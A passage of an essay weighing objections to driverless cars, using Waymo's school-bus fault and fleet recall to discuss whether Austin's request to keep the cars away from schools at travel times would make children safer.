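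A better objection is that driverless cars make mistakes other road users would never expect and so can't easily protect themselves against. Few attentive drivers would stop for a school bus and then drive past because they thought they were blocking it, or pull over with somebody under the car. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can also affect a whole fleet, as the school-bus fault did in all 3,067 cars that Waymo recalled. The fix reached all of them within two weeks, faster than any campaign could improve human driving, but it apparently wasn't enough.

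Defenders can answer that human drivers fail in ways that driverless cars don't, such as by falling asleep or drinking, and that a strange crash is no worse for the victim than an ordinary one. That answer supports allowing the cars on the road at all, but it is much weaker when the company already knows about a fault, because the company then has choices other than running the whole fleet or parking it. Austin, for example, asked only for the cars to stay away while children were travelling to and from school.

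Even that restriction could backfire, because some people who would have taken a Waymo would drive instead, and human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Overall, Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is also true near schools at those hours, keeping the cars away might put more children in danger. Waymo's published comparison doesn't separate out school hours or children, so we can't tell from it whether the restriction would make children safer.
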